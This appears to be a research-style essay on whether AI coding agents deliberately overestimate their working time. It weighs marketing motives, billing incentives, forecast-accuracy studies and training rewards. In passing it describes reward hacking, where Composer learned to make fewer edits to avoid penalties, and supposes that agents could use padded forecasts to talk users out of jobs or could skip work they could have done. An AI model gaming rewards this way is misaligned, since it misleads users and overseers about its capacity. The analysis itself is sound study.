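Under this kind of billing, a company could profit directly by exaggerating effort, because it counts the tokens itself. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco et al., 2025) points out that the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way, so a provider could report a longer division than the model used and charge for the difference. A customer who sees only the finished text can't tell. The paper presents a method for overcharging without arousing suspicion, and shows that charging by the character would remove the incentive. These results show that overcharging is possible, but they aren't evidence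 that any company has done it.

An agent's time forecast doesn't affect the bill. An agent that uses $30 of tokens earns its maker $30 whether it predicts ten weeks or an hour. At most, the longer forecast makes $30 look cheap, as the Replit customer suspected.

AI companies also compete by promising lower token use, even where higher use would earn them more money. Anthropic advertised Fable 5 as using fewer tokens than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes a customer who reported using up to 20% fewer than with other models.

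### What a long forecast costs the seller

A company that designed its model's estimates purely for profit would want a high figure for human time and a low one for its own agent, such as ten weeks for a developer to build an app and two hours for the agent. But models overestimate how long they will take themselves, which makes the agent less appealing. That counts against deliberate tuning, unless the company expects to gain more from pleasing customers when the agent finishes early than it loses from customers put off by the long estimate.

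Suppose a task brings in profit V per user, a share d of users drop it because the estimate is too long, and each remaining user later brings in extra profit g because the agent finished early. Padding the estimate raises profit only if (1 − d)(V + g) is greater than V, or g is greater than Vd/(1 − d). The extra profit from each remaining user must therefore exceed about 11% of V if one user in ten drops the task, and 100% of V if half do.

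There seems to be no published figure for d or g for AI agents. The research on promises suggests that g is small, since people gave little credit for getting more than they were promised. The retail evidence suggests that d is small for a one-day delay, but models can estimate weeks for work that takes minutes.

A long time estimate can lose the seller money even if the user doesn't abandon the task. Someone who hears that a full rebuild will take three weeks and a patch two hours may settle for the patch, and agents sometimes make that choice themselves. Someone who gives up on having an app built might ask how to build it by hand. By Anthropic's figures, that conversation would use about a fifteenth as many tokens as having the app built.

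Customers can also take the job to a competitor whose agent estimates an hour, and switching may be very easy. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week as OpenAI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The incentive is different under a flat subscription, because each extra task uses computing power and brings in no more money. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks after the June launch, and planned to charge for it separately from then until it had enough capacity. A company in that position might not mind if a long estimate discouraged some subscribers from using the model. But its reason for padding the estimate would then be to reduce use, which is nearly the opposite of trying to impress.

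## How wrong are models' forecasts of their own working time?

The seller's incentives matter here only if models overestimate how long their work takes, and so far most of the evidence that they do has come from annoyed users. A few researchers have tested it properly, by asking a model how long a task will take and then timing the model. Leading models do tend to overestimate, but the size of the error varies a lot. In the newest experiment, two of the three models typically overestimated by only 30% to 40%.

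### Tasks that take seconds

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) used 68 tasks that a model can finish in a single answer, ranging from a tweet to a program that searches text for patterns. Most answers took between 1 and 90 seconds. Before each task, the model got a description and the question "How long will it take you to complete this?", and had to reply with just a number and a unit. Garikaparthi then measured the wall-clock time from the request to the end of the answer.

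In the median case, OpenAI's GPT-5 forecast 6.11 times the actual duration, and the older GPT-4o forecast 3.60 times. Two small open models that Garikaparthi ran on local hardware, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to underestimate, with median ratios of forecast to actual time of 0.55 and 0.78. A ratio of 0.55 means forecasting 11 seconds for an answer that takes 20.

The overestimates came from the models that OpenAI sells, but this may reflect speed rather than marketing, because the local models were slower. In another part of the study, a typical GPT-4o answer took about 8 seconds and a typical OLMo3 answer about 27. If OLMo3 had run three times as fast and made the same guesses, its median ratio would have been 1.65, an overestimate. OLMo3's guesses were also unrelated to how long each task took, with a correlation of −0.06, compared with 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o.

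The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, since it gave "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as examples of how to answer. Answering "30 seconds" every time would overestimate GPT-4o's typical working time by a factor of nearly four, which is about as far off as GPT-4o's own forecasts were. The same answer would be roughly right for OLMo3.

GPT-5's forecasts were closer to its actual working time when it worked more slowly. Garikaparthi repeated the 68 tasks at four effort settings, and the median ratio was 7.78 at minimal, 8.87 at low, 6.05 at medium and 3.78 at high. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the longer runtimes, which happened to be closer to the forecasts.

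Feedback may help more. GPT-5 overestimated its working time on five tasks by an average factor of 13.2. After learning how large its error was on one of them, it overestimated its time on five new tasks by a factor of 2.3. Some of that improvement could be luck, since the two sets of tasks were different.

Garikaparthi also tried six small jobs for agents, such as building a web page or refactoring old code. GPT-5 finished each job in 41 to 75 seconds, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o's forecasts were 11 and 15 times too long on the two jobs it finished within 12 seconds. Its other four runs took about ten minutes each, and its forecasts for them ranged from less than half the actual time to twice the actual time. GPT-4o succeeded on only a third of the jobs, and when an agent gets stuck, a forecast that would have been too long can easily become too short.

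### Knowing which task is longer

A model could misjudge how many seconds a task will take and still correctly predict which of two tasks will take longer. The models picked the longer task in nearly all random pairs. These pairs were too easy to be informative, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other, so Garikaparthi put together 26 harder pairs.

Eleven of the pairs were "counter-intuitive", meaning that the task labelled as harder took less time. For example, writing a program for a type of cache (labelled hard) took 9.4 seconds, while solving a logic puzzle (labelled medium) took 10.1 seconds. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 of the 11 pairs (18%). The other three models scored 45% to 55%, about the same as chance.

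Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by how hard a task sounds and has no information about its own speed. That is plausible, but the test had only 11 pairs. Random guessing would do as badly as GPT-5 about 3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four random guessers would do that badly is about 12%. In four of the pairs, the two times differed by less than 10%. In one of those, the harder task was slower on average (3.85 seconds against 3.72), but Garikaparthi based the right answer on which task was slower in most of six runs.

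The pairs would also mislead anyone who expects harder tasks to take longer, as they usually do. GPT-5's near-perfect scores on random pairs suggest that it can usefully estimate which of two tasks will take longer. It fails on the exceptions, where it would need some information about how it works through tasks.

### Tasks that take minutes or hours

Most complaints concern agents doing much bigger jobs than these. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured forecasts for such work in October, using 222 tasks from 18 existing tests of AI ability. The quickest tasks are multiple-choice science questions, and others involve editing PowerPoint slides, repairing software, or rebuilding a program without seeing its code.

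The study tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. In one session, the agent read the task and forecast how many minutes it would take. In a separate session, it did the task with no time limit or requested duration, to measure its natural runtime. Separate sessions matter because an agent that has just forecast 20 minutes might speed up or slow down to match.

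| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too long | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median natural runtime | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Bias factor | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical miss | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Slope | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

All three models overestimated more often than they underestimated. Even Fable's split, with 63% of forecasts too long and 37% too short, is too uneven to be chance. If each of its 216 forecasts had been equally likely to be too long or too short, a split like this would come up less than once in a thousand tries. (Fable gave no number for six tasks.) People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy.

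Every model tested tends to overestimate its working time, and the bias factor measures by how much. Sol's factor of 3 means that it would typically forecast 30 minutes for a ten-minute job. Astra and Fable overestimate only modestly, and would typically forecast 14 and 13 minutes for the same job.

The typical miss counts errors in both directions, so it also reflects how scattered the forecasts are. Astra's 2.9 means that it might well forecast 29 minutes for a ten-minute job, or three and a half. Combining its three error figures shows that its overestimates and underestimates were both out by a factor of about 3. Its overall bias toward long forecasts therefore comes from overestimating more often, rather than by larger factors. The same is roughly true of Fable. Sol's overestimates were typically out by a factor of more than 4, and its rarer underestimates by about 2.

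The slope shows whether forecasts grow with the length of the job. When a job takes ten times as long, the forecast is about eight times as long at a slope of 0.89 and about thirteen times as long at Astra's 1.12. Both are close to proportional, so these models can tell a long job from a short one, even though they are often wrong about any particular job. By contrast, in the same researchers' August study, two older models guessed around an hour and a half for most programs they had to rebuild.

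Astra and Fable are poor examples of underpromising. Astra took longer than its forecast on about a third of the tasks, and Fable on slightly more. A company that padded forecasts to please customers would presumably want its agent to almost never be late, and padding by a factor of 1.3 or 1.4 is far too little to achieve that when forecasts are this scattered. Sol is a better example, since it finished early on about five tasks in six.

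### Why the anecdotes are so much worse

No forecast in the table is nearly as wrong as an estimate of weeks for work that took minutes. The Replit user who built an app in under 2 hours remembered a forecast of 120 hours, which would be at least 60 times too long. An estimate of a week for a 15-minute job is 160 times too long, even if the week means only 40 working hours.

Part of the difference is probably that people post about the most absurd estimates they get and rarely about accurate ones, such as a 15-minute estimate for a task that took the agent 13 minutes.

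The question also differs, because Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long a task would take "you" and required an answer in minutes, whereas the timeline in an agent's project plan may describe human labour.

In the August study, models' estimates for a human were three to four times as long as their estimates for themselves. If the newer models have the same gap, a human estimate mistaken for the agent's own would be very roughly 4 to 6 times too long for Astra or Fable, and 9 to 12 times too long for Sol. On bigger jobs the gap grew to roughly tenfold, which would make Sol's plan about 30 times too long. An error that large would come close to accounting for the Replit user's 120 hours, especially if the plan was one of Sol's worse guesses.

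When a Replit user got the agent to estimate its own working time, the error shrank to a factor of two, which would not be unusual in AgentTime.

This explanation still needs a direct test. Neither Garikaparthi nor Ofengenden and Andriushchenko recorded the timelines that agents include unprompted in their plans, so data is scarcest for the estimates that annoy users most.

### Other models, and forecasts of cost

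AgentTime covers models from only two companies. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say cost kept them from adding more, and the whole project, including experiments on other time skills, came to about $93,000 at list prices. Researchers have tested a wider range of models on the related task of predicting how many tokens a job will use, and those models err in the opposite direction.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 500 real programming problems. The models included Google's Gemini 3 Pro, two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, and several from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agent could look through the code before making its forecast.

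In a study by Bai and colleagues, all eight models underestimated the tokens they would need. The error was largest for input tokens, which accumulate because an agent rereads its whole history at every step. Actual use ran into the millions while the forecasts stayed low. The forecasts correlated only weakly with actual use, at 0.39 at best. The prompt included a worked example that could have lowered the forecasts, but the models also underestimated without it.

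Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found the same tendency when they asked models partway through a job. They recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each run to the model that produced it and asked at every step how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say the job was impossible. Three of the four kinds of job (box-pushing puzzles, information searches and software repairs) used tokens. The fourth was a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space.

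In all 20 combinations of model and job type, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B leaned most strongly toward underestimating, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 came closest to balance. The ranges the models gave were also unreliable. On software repairs that succeeded, the share of ranges that contained the true figure went from 6.5% for Qwen to 44.3% for GPT-5.2.

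These results are relevant to the suspicion about underpromising, although they don't measure clock time, since even the warehouse's weeks were simulated. A company that wanted its model to underpromise in general would also have it overestimate costs, so that customers were pleased when the bill came in lower. Claude and GPT models underestimate costs instead, which is evidence against a general habit of padding, whether from caution or marketing. The models could still pad only their time estimates, which users probably ask for more often than token estimates.

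There seem to be no comparable measurements of time forecasts for Gemini or the large Chinese models. If those models forecast their own working time accurately, the suspicion about OpenAI and Anthropic would look stronger. If they overestimated just as much, the companies would have to share either a motive or a source of error.

### What moves the numbers

Each agent in AgentTime did each task only once without a time limit, so part of the typical miss comes from chance variation in runtime. Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times, and on average the highest token count was about twice the lowest. If runtimes vary as much, even a forecaster who knew the median runtime of every task would typically miss by a factor of about 1.3. That is a small part of misses by factors of 2.6 to 3.8, and this variation should mostly cancel out of the bias factor over 222 tasks.

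The mix of tasks has a larger effect. In *Your agents are not time aware*, Sol's forecasts were about 7 times too long, compared with 3 times in October. The August set contained a higher share of short quiz questions, and Sol's forecasts were worst on short tasks. A single bias factor is therefore unlikely to describe a model on every kind of work.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran every agent at its maximum reasoning effort, which generally makes a model take longer. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's effort from minimal to high, the median overestimate halved. Users who choose lower settings may therefore see larger overestimates than the table suggests, although the newer models might adjust their forecasts in a way GPT-5 didn't.

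Server speed matters for the same reason. Anthropic runs Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for customers who pay for the fast mode. If it sped up Fable 5.1 by the same factor and the forecasts stayed the same, Fable 5.1's bias factor would rise from 1.3 to more than 3, which is about the same as Sol's.

All three models had a median forecast of 15 minutes. Most of the difference between Sol's bias factor and Fable's therefore comes from how long the two models worked. OpenAI could make Sol appear to underpromise even more just by speeding it up.

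## Can ignorance of their own speed explain the overestimates?

A model without information about its own speed has to base its forecasts on something else, and most of its training text about working time describes people. This is the main alternative to the marketing explanation, and it accounts for the overestimates without assuming a motive. If it is right, a model's forecasts should resemble the time people take, and they should stay the same when something outside the model changes its speed.

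### What a model cannot observe

An agent's runtime is roughly N/v + W, where N is the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning, v is the number it writes per second, and W is the time it spends waiting for tools such as test programs. In *Your agents are not time aware*, agents that rebuilt existing programs spent more than 80% of their runtime thinking and writing, so a good forecast depended heavily on v.

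The model can't look up its own speed, v. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 20 on a consumer graphics card, or 8 through a company's servers, including network delays. Speed also depends on how many other requests the hardware is handling, and none of this information appears in the prompt. Some companies sell the same model at two speeds, so there can be two correct estimates for the same task.

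A model also gets no signal of time passing while it writes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko saw an extreme case when they asked agents to work for set periods. Fable 5.1 had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question but reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, supposedly to stay within the limit. It answered after 15 minutes.

The researchers also gave agents 23 tasks and asked after each one how long it had taken. With a tool that reported elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. Without the tool they were still good, because session logs are full of timestamps. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other time cues, Sol's typical miss rose from 1.07 to 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Quiz questions caused much of the increase, and misses on the other tasks were between 1.4 and 2. The stripped logs also left out the models' hidden reasoning,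 so the agents had less information besides the missing time cues. Still, the agents had mostly relied on those cues to tell how long a task took.

Agents without a clock also seem to copy each other. *Your agents are not time aware* looked at AI Village, a project in which several companies' agents work together on computers. When an agent saw another's time estimate, its own next guess was typically within 2 minutes of that estimate, compared with 19 minutes in similar cases where it hadn't seen one. An agent with good information of its own would have less reason to copy others.

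Models have some ability to judge time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that they can use the amount of text as a rough guide to which of two conversations took longer. This method is sensible once a job is finished. In a preliminary study of 200 runs each in Claude Code and Codex, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the number of events in an agent's log correlated with its runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, slightly better than the agents' own reports did. But an agent can't use this method to estimate a job before it starts, because there is no log yet.

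Giving the agent a clock doesn't solve this. OpenAI added one to Codex in June, according to *Time-Aware Agents* (2026). The harness can insert the current time into the conversation before the model's turns, and the model can call a tool to check it. An agent can then notice that a test has been running for twenty minutes, but a clock can't show how long future work will take. Agents in the October experiments could check the time, and Astra did this well enough to typically come within a factor of 1.2 of the duration the researchers requested, but it still missed its own forecasts by a factor of nearly 3.

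### Human durations in the training text

Missing information explains why forecasts are inaccurate, but not why they are too long. A model without information about its speed could just as easily underestimate how long a task will take, as the small open models did. The explanation therefore also needs a reason for the guesses to be long, and the obvious candidate is the many human schedules in the training text.

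The essay that compared models' estimates to prices in the wrong currency calls this "anthropocentric time bias" and puts the error at a factor of ten to a thousand. It argues that the two causes reinforce each other, because a model that has never observed its own speed has no reason to correct a human figure. Telling the model it is fast doesn't help much, because "fast" isn't a number. The essay suggests giving it an exchange rate, such as ten minutes of its time for a week of a person's.

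No single ratio of human time to model time would be right for every task, though. Bai and colleagues compared the tokens that agents used on 500 programming problems with experts' ratings of how long each problem would take a person. The two rankings were only weakly correlated (0.32). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average for problems rated at over an hour, and about 11% of those rated at over an hour took fewer than the average for problems rated at under 15 minutes. Tokens aren't the same as time, but they account for much of the time a model takes. A model that knew exactly how long people take, and divided by the right constant, would therefore be roughly right on average but often badly wrong about a particular task.

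### Asking about somebody else's time

If models simply repeated human durations, their estimates wouldn't depend on whose time the question asked about. *Your agents are not time aware* tested this directly in 4,100 new sessions of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, varying whether the question asked about "you", an AI agent or a human professional.

Small changes in wording can shift a model's answers, so the experiment included two checks. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the forecasts by around 10%, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed them by about 3%. Asking about a person instead of the model made the forecasts about four times longer for Fable and three times longer for Sol, differences far too large for small changes in wording to explain.

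The models do predict shorter times for themselves than for humans, but not short enough. In the same study, Fable divided its human estimate by 4 when it should have divided by roughly 12, so its forecasts for itself were about 3 times too long. Sol divided by 3 instead of about 21, which made its forecasts about 7 times too long. People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call anchoring, when they start from a familiar number and don't adjust it enough.

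The pattern across tasks fits this explanation quite well. On short tasks, neither model expected to be faster than a person, and their forecasts were furthest off. On long tasks, they expected to be about ten times as fast, and their forecasts were more accurate. The main exception was OSWorld, a test of computer use, where both models expected a human expert to beat an AI. That might once have been a fair judgment, and a model could easily have learned it from text about older, clumsier agents.

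The reasons the models gave were less revealing. They occasionally named the individual who had written the original program when forecasting for a person, but when forecasting for themselves they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being an AI. These reasons may not match how the models arrived at their numbers, but they show no sign that the models calculated from their own speed.

The question about "a frontier AI agent" also bears on the marketing theory. If a company had trained its model to pad forecasts of its own work, the model should predict a longer time for itself than for another AI doing the same job. Both models instead predicted slightly less time for themselves, which fits poorly with underpromising. This isn't decisive, because a habit of padding might spread to forecasts for any AI, and a model that expects to beat its rivals makes its maker look good in a different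 way.

### An hour and a half for everything

The clearest evidence of guessing comes from ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a working program and its documentation and must write new code that behaves the same way, without internet access. For the August study, Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 ran in Codex. Each had to forecast its own working time on the first line of its output, then do the task.

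| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 99 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Average runtime | 85 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 of the runtime | 64% | 1% |
| Slope | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Both models guessed around an hour and a half for most programs. Opus happened to work for about that long, which is why it looks like a decent forecaster in the third row and GPT-5.5 looks like a very poor one. The low slopes show that the forecasts changed little with the actual working time. When one program took Opus ten times as long as another, its forecast was only about 1.7 times as long. On the programs that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as inflated as GPT-5.5's for the same programs.

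The averages for the OpenAI and Anthropic agents differed because the two agents stopped working at different points, so the difference isn't evidence that OpenAI had tuned its model to underpromise and Anthropic hadn't.

A weakness of this experiment is that an agent that has just forecast 90 minutes might try to use all that time. The researchers therefore repeated it with newer models, putting the forecast and the work in separate sessions. Opus 5 still took a median of 93 minutes, while Sol tended to stop after about 30, almost regardless of the program. Both still tended to overestimate how long they would take.

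They also varied how much information the models had before forecasting. Some forecasts were based on the task description alone, some on the documentation as well, and some on a chance to try the program with tools. The extra information didn't consistently make the forecasts more accurate, and it made Sol predict longer times. This is to be expected if the models lack facts about themselves rather than about the task, because examining a program more closely reveals more work to do but not how quickly the agent will do it.

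Forecasts didn't vary much with the harness either. On ProgramBench tasks, Fable's forecasts in Codex and Claude Code were within 20% of each other, although the harness can greatly change how long an agent works. In their experiment on requested durations, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko later swapped the harness used with the newer Fable 5.1, which typically took 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code. Part of the difference may come from the different provider they used for the swapped runs. Either way, a forecast that ignores the harness will be wrong in at least one harness.

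### Did the newer models stop guessing?

In October, the slopes for all three models were close to 1, so the flat guess didn't reappear. Newer models may be better at estimating time, but the tasks had also changed. The October set ranged from quiz questions to training another AI model, and an agent can tell that the training will take longer without knowing its own speed. ProgramBench tasks all have the same form, so an agent can't use that clue there.

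A model that judges program size very well can also get a low slope if its runtime barely depends on size, as would happen if Sol worked for about thirty minutes on nearly any program. A fairer test would calculate the slope separately for each kind of task in the October set, using several runs of each task. If the slopes stayed near 1, the newer models would have learned to forecast, whereas a fall towards 0 would mean they were only recognising the kind of job.

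Sol's overestimate fell from 7 times to 3 times between the two studies as the mix of tasks changed, so neither figure is good evidence that someone at OpenAI chose the margin.

### Why token forecasts are too low

In a comment under the August post, its lead author writes that the BAGEN study "came up with opposite conclusions for budget estimation". The direction was opposite, since Lin and colleagues found underestimates in BAGEN. But they asked about tokens and simulated resources, not how many minutes an agent would take. They also told the agent how much it had used so far, information a model doesn't have when it forecasts its working time.

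The timing of the question doesn't explain the difference. In a pilot on two of the four kinds of job, Lin and colleagues asked for a single figure at the start, and all five models still guessed too low more often than too high.

The models' training text may be a better explanation. People have written a lot about how long software takes to build, but until recently almost nothing about how many tokens an agent uses. A model that based its token estimate on ordinary chats would guess far too low, since Bai and colleagues found that an agent's programming job uses about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. Ignorance could therefore lead a model to overestimate time and underestimate tokens, because it would use the nearest familiar figure in both cases. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it would account for both errors, while a general habit of padding estimates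 would account only for the overestimates of time.

The two errors are also consistent with models underestimating their own speed. If a model expects to write half as many tokens as it will and to take three times as long, its forecasts imply a writing speed one sixth of the real one. *Your agents are not time aware* reports that models tend to underestimate how fast they generate text. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the worst token forecasts were for text that agents read, which they do much faster than writing, and a model may not connect its token and time forecasts at all.

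Lin and colleagues also ran a training experiment that bears on whether models have better estimates than the ones they give. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to predict whether an attempt at a box-pushing puzzle would succeed within its token budget. Examples alone raised its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. They concluded that the model already had the ability and only needed to learn to express it.

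Predicting the number of tokens was much harder. Before training, 10.5% of the model's predicted ranges contained the true figure. Training on examples, and then with rewards for good ranges, raised this to 47%. On a different kind of task, trained models scored only 17% to 36% of what they had scored on the task they had practised.

If a model had a good estimate but didn't report it, a little training should get the model to report it. That happened with the yes-or-no question but not with the amounts, which suggests that the model had no good estimate of the amounts. However, a small open model predicting tokens is very different from Sol predicting minutes. The same experiment on a commercial model's time forecasts would be much more informative.

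### Agents that act on their own forecasts

Forecasts that are too long can do more damage when the agent itself relies on them. Suppose an agent will spend up to an hour on a proper repair before it settles for a quick patch. If its forecasts are three times too long, it will reject every repair that would take more than twenty minutes, including those it could have finished within the hour.

This would explain the quick patches users complain about. The wrong-currency essay adds that the phases in an agent's plan often make sense only for people, who have to sleep, so an agent gains nothing by stopping between them.

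An agent may refuse a job it could finish in ten minutes, but poor token forecasts cause the opposite problem, and the agent may carry on with a job it will never finish. In runs that Lin and colleagues knew would fail, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget. Stopping as soon as a model judged the job impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

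A cynic could attribute the second mistake to a profit motive, because customers who pay by the token also pay for failed runs. The first is harder to explain that way, because the vendor earns nothing when the agent talks itself out of attempting a job.

A contractor who underpromises to impress a customer may quote three weeks, but he still plans the work around the one week he expects it to take. If an AI agent chooses a quick patch over a full repair because it forecasts three weeks for the repair, it is using the long estimate in its own planning, so it probably has no shorter private estimate.

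This argument could fail in two ways. Training that rewarded long time estimates might also change the estimates an agent acts on, turning a deliberate exaggeration to promote sales into a real mistake. Or the agent might cut the job short for some other reason, such as a habit of stopping early, and use the forecast as an excuse. Sol's behaviour on ProgramBench gives the second explanation some support. Sol usually stopped well before its forecast time was up, so the forecast can't have determined when it stopped.

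The evidence of harm is also anecdotal, and nobody seems to have measured how often the harm occurs. Researchers could give the same large jobs to two groups of agents, provide only one group with accurate runtimes from earlier jobs, and compare how much work each group attempts. If the informed agents attempted more, the long forecasts would be reducing how much work agents take on.

### Why hasn't anyone fixed it?

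Ignorance can explain why models began to overestimate how long they would take, but not why they still do. AI companies can record how long their agents take, and could train models on those records or show them to the model before it forecasts. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that Astra is good at keeping to a requested duration because its training emphasised instructions of that kind. If so, OpenAI can teach a model a good deal about managing time when it wants to.

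A company that benefits from long forecasts would have less reason to correct them, even if it did nothing to cause them. This is a weaker charge than deliberate tuning, and the evidence so far doesn't rule it out. But the benefit is doubtful, and there are more ordinary explanations, such as other work seeming more urgent. It is also hard to tell from the results whether OpenAI has tried to correct the forecasts, because Astra's are much less inflated than Sol's largely because Astra takes longer to do the work.

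## Could training reward padded estimates without anyone intending it?

A model could learn to pad its forecasts by accident if padded forecasts kept earning higher rewards in training. Whoever or whatever gives the reward, known as the grader, would have to meet three conditions:

1. The grader sees the forecast.
2. The grader knows how long the work took, or has to wait for it.
3. The grader gives a higher score when the work finishes early.

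Training could reward padded estimates if graders favored agents that beat their forecasts, such as one that forecasts an hour and finishes in twenty minutes. The grader would have to know both the forecast and the runtime. A grader who knows only the forecast can only judge whether an hour sounds reasonable. Even a grader who knows both might not care, or might mark the agent down for a bad guess. The model would also have to give forecasts during training, and in a typical coding exercise the agent has to fix a bug without estimating how long that will take.

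### Comparing written answers

In one common kind of training, a grader compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. If the prompt asks for a project plan, the grader can see that one estimate is two weeks and the other is two days. But nobody has carried out either plan, so the grader can't reward one for finishing ahead of its estimate.

Some pairs of answers used in training are ranked without a grader. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) describes the data behind OLMo 3, a family of open models. Another model judged half of the pairs. In the other half, an answer from a large model automatically counted as better than one from a much smaller model. If the large model tends to write long timelines, OLMo could copy that habit without learning that finishing early is rewarded.

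Written comparisons can still affect the numbers a model gives. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models, which are trained to score answers the way people would. They consistently rated the same answer higher when it came with a high confidence score than with a low one, even if the answer was poor. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model also penalized hedging, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with phrases of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters also disliked hedging.

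If newer reward models have the same bias, they would score "this will take two weeks" higher than "somewhere between two days and two weeks". That would make forecasts sound more certain, but not necessarily longer. A grader who wants the job done might even prefer a shorter forecast. In *Giving calibrated time estimates can have social costs*, a software engineer describes giving realistic estimates and looking slow or lazy next to colleagues who promised to finish sooner and then ran over.

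### Rewarding speed

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its own coding model by scoring finished jobs. The reward depends mainly on the quality of the solution, with smaller rewards for things such as coding style and communication. Cursor then subtracts a penalty for effort:

C = ((1 + ke)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here e is a weighted count of the tokens, tool calls and turns the agent used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is 2, the penalty simplifies to e/(1 + e). Going from 1 unit of effort to 2 then raises the penalty by about 0.17, while going from 10 to 11 raises it by less than 0.01, so the pressure to be quick is strongest on easy jobs.

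The penalty does not depend on the agent's forecast, so an agent that finishes in ten minutes loses the same amount whether it predicted ten minutes or a hundred.

But rewarding speed can still make overestimates worse, because a model's bias factor rises if it gets faster while its forecasts stay the same. With a penalty like Cursor's, forecasts for easy jobs would probably become outdated fastest. That would fit the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose forecasts were worst on short tasks, although OpenAI may train it quite differently.

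In that case, the commercial aim of making the product faster would have produced the overestimates without anyone rewarding them. The long forecast would still be the model's best guess, so the model wouldn't be padding.

### Ratings from people who waited

Users of a finished product can much more easily reward a model for finishing early. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. In one test, this reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and latency by 10.3%.

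A user who gives Composer a job sees any forecast it makes and then waits for the result, so the user's reaction could depend on both. Users now usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects agents to do longer jobs in the background and users to judge the complete result, which would give an agent more room to beat its forecast.

Users may not connect a pleasant surprise with the forecast that caused it. The engineer who wrote about realistic estimates says managers dislike a long estimate immediately but only sometimes notice an early finish, days or weeks later. Training can reward the forecast even if users don't make the connection. When Cursor trained Composer 2, it applied the final reward to everything the model wrote during a job, which would include a forecast at the start. If early finishes earned slightly better ratings, padding could increase over many jobs.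 That small difference in ratings could also be lost in noise, because Jackson and colleagues found rewards from real users noisy and needed large batches of them to make progress.

A long forecast might also help a model avoid bad scores. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The model made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor changed the reward. A forecast of three weeks could also help an agent avoid penalties if it persuaded users to abandon jobs that the agent would probably fail. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that this has happened.

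Companies don't always train on ratings like these. Claude Code sometimes asks users how Claude is doing in the current session, and by then they may well have seen a forecast and waited for the work. Anthropic's *Data usage* rules out training its models on the responses. It does allow training on sessions from consumer accounts whose owners have left the relevant setting on, so users' reactions could still reach the model through those sessions.

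### How much padding would pay?

A simple model shows how large an accidental overestimate could get. Let x be the forecast divided by the runtime, and suppose that the reward is

R(x) = b ln(x) − cx

where b is the pleasure of an early finish and c is the cost of a discouraging quote. The logarithm is zero when the agent finishes exactly on time and negative when it is late. Each doubling of x adds the same amount of pleasure, while the cost of the long quote keeps growing in proportion.

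The reward is highest where its slope, b/x − c, is zero, which is at x = b/c. If b is three times c, training would push the model towards consistently overestimating threefold. An accurate forecast would then get a reward of −c, a threefold overestimate about 0.3c, and a hundredfold overestimate about −86c.

To produce Sol's bias factor of about 3 in October, early finishes would therefore have to matter about three times as much to a grader as discouraging quotes. For Fable 5.1's factor of 1.3, they would have to matter only slightly more. For the Replit user's 120-hour forecast, which was at least 60 times too long, they would have to matter at least 60 times as much. It's hard to see why any grader would care so little about being told that a two-hour job will take weeks.

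The formula also predicts the same overestimate on every task, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Fable 5's and Sol's forecasts were more accurate on longer tasks. The ratio of b to c could vary with task length, though if it can take any value for any task, the formula can explain any set of forecasts.

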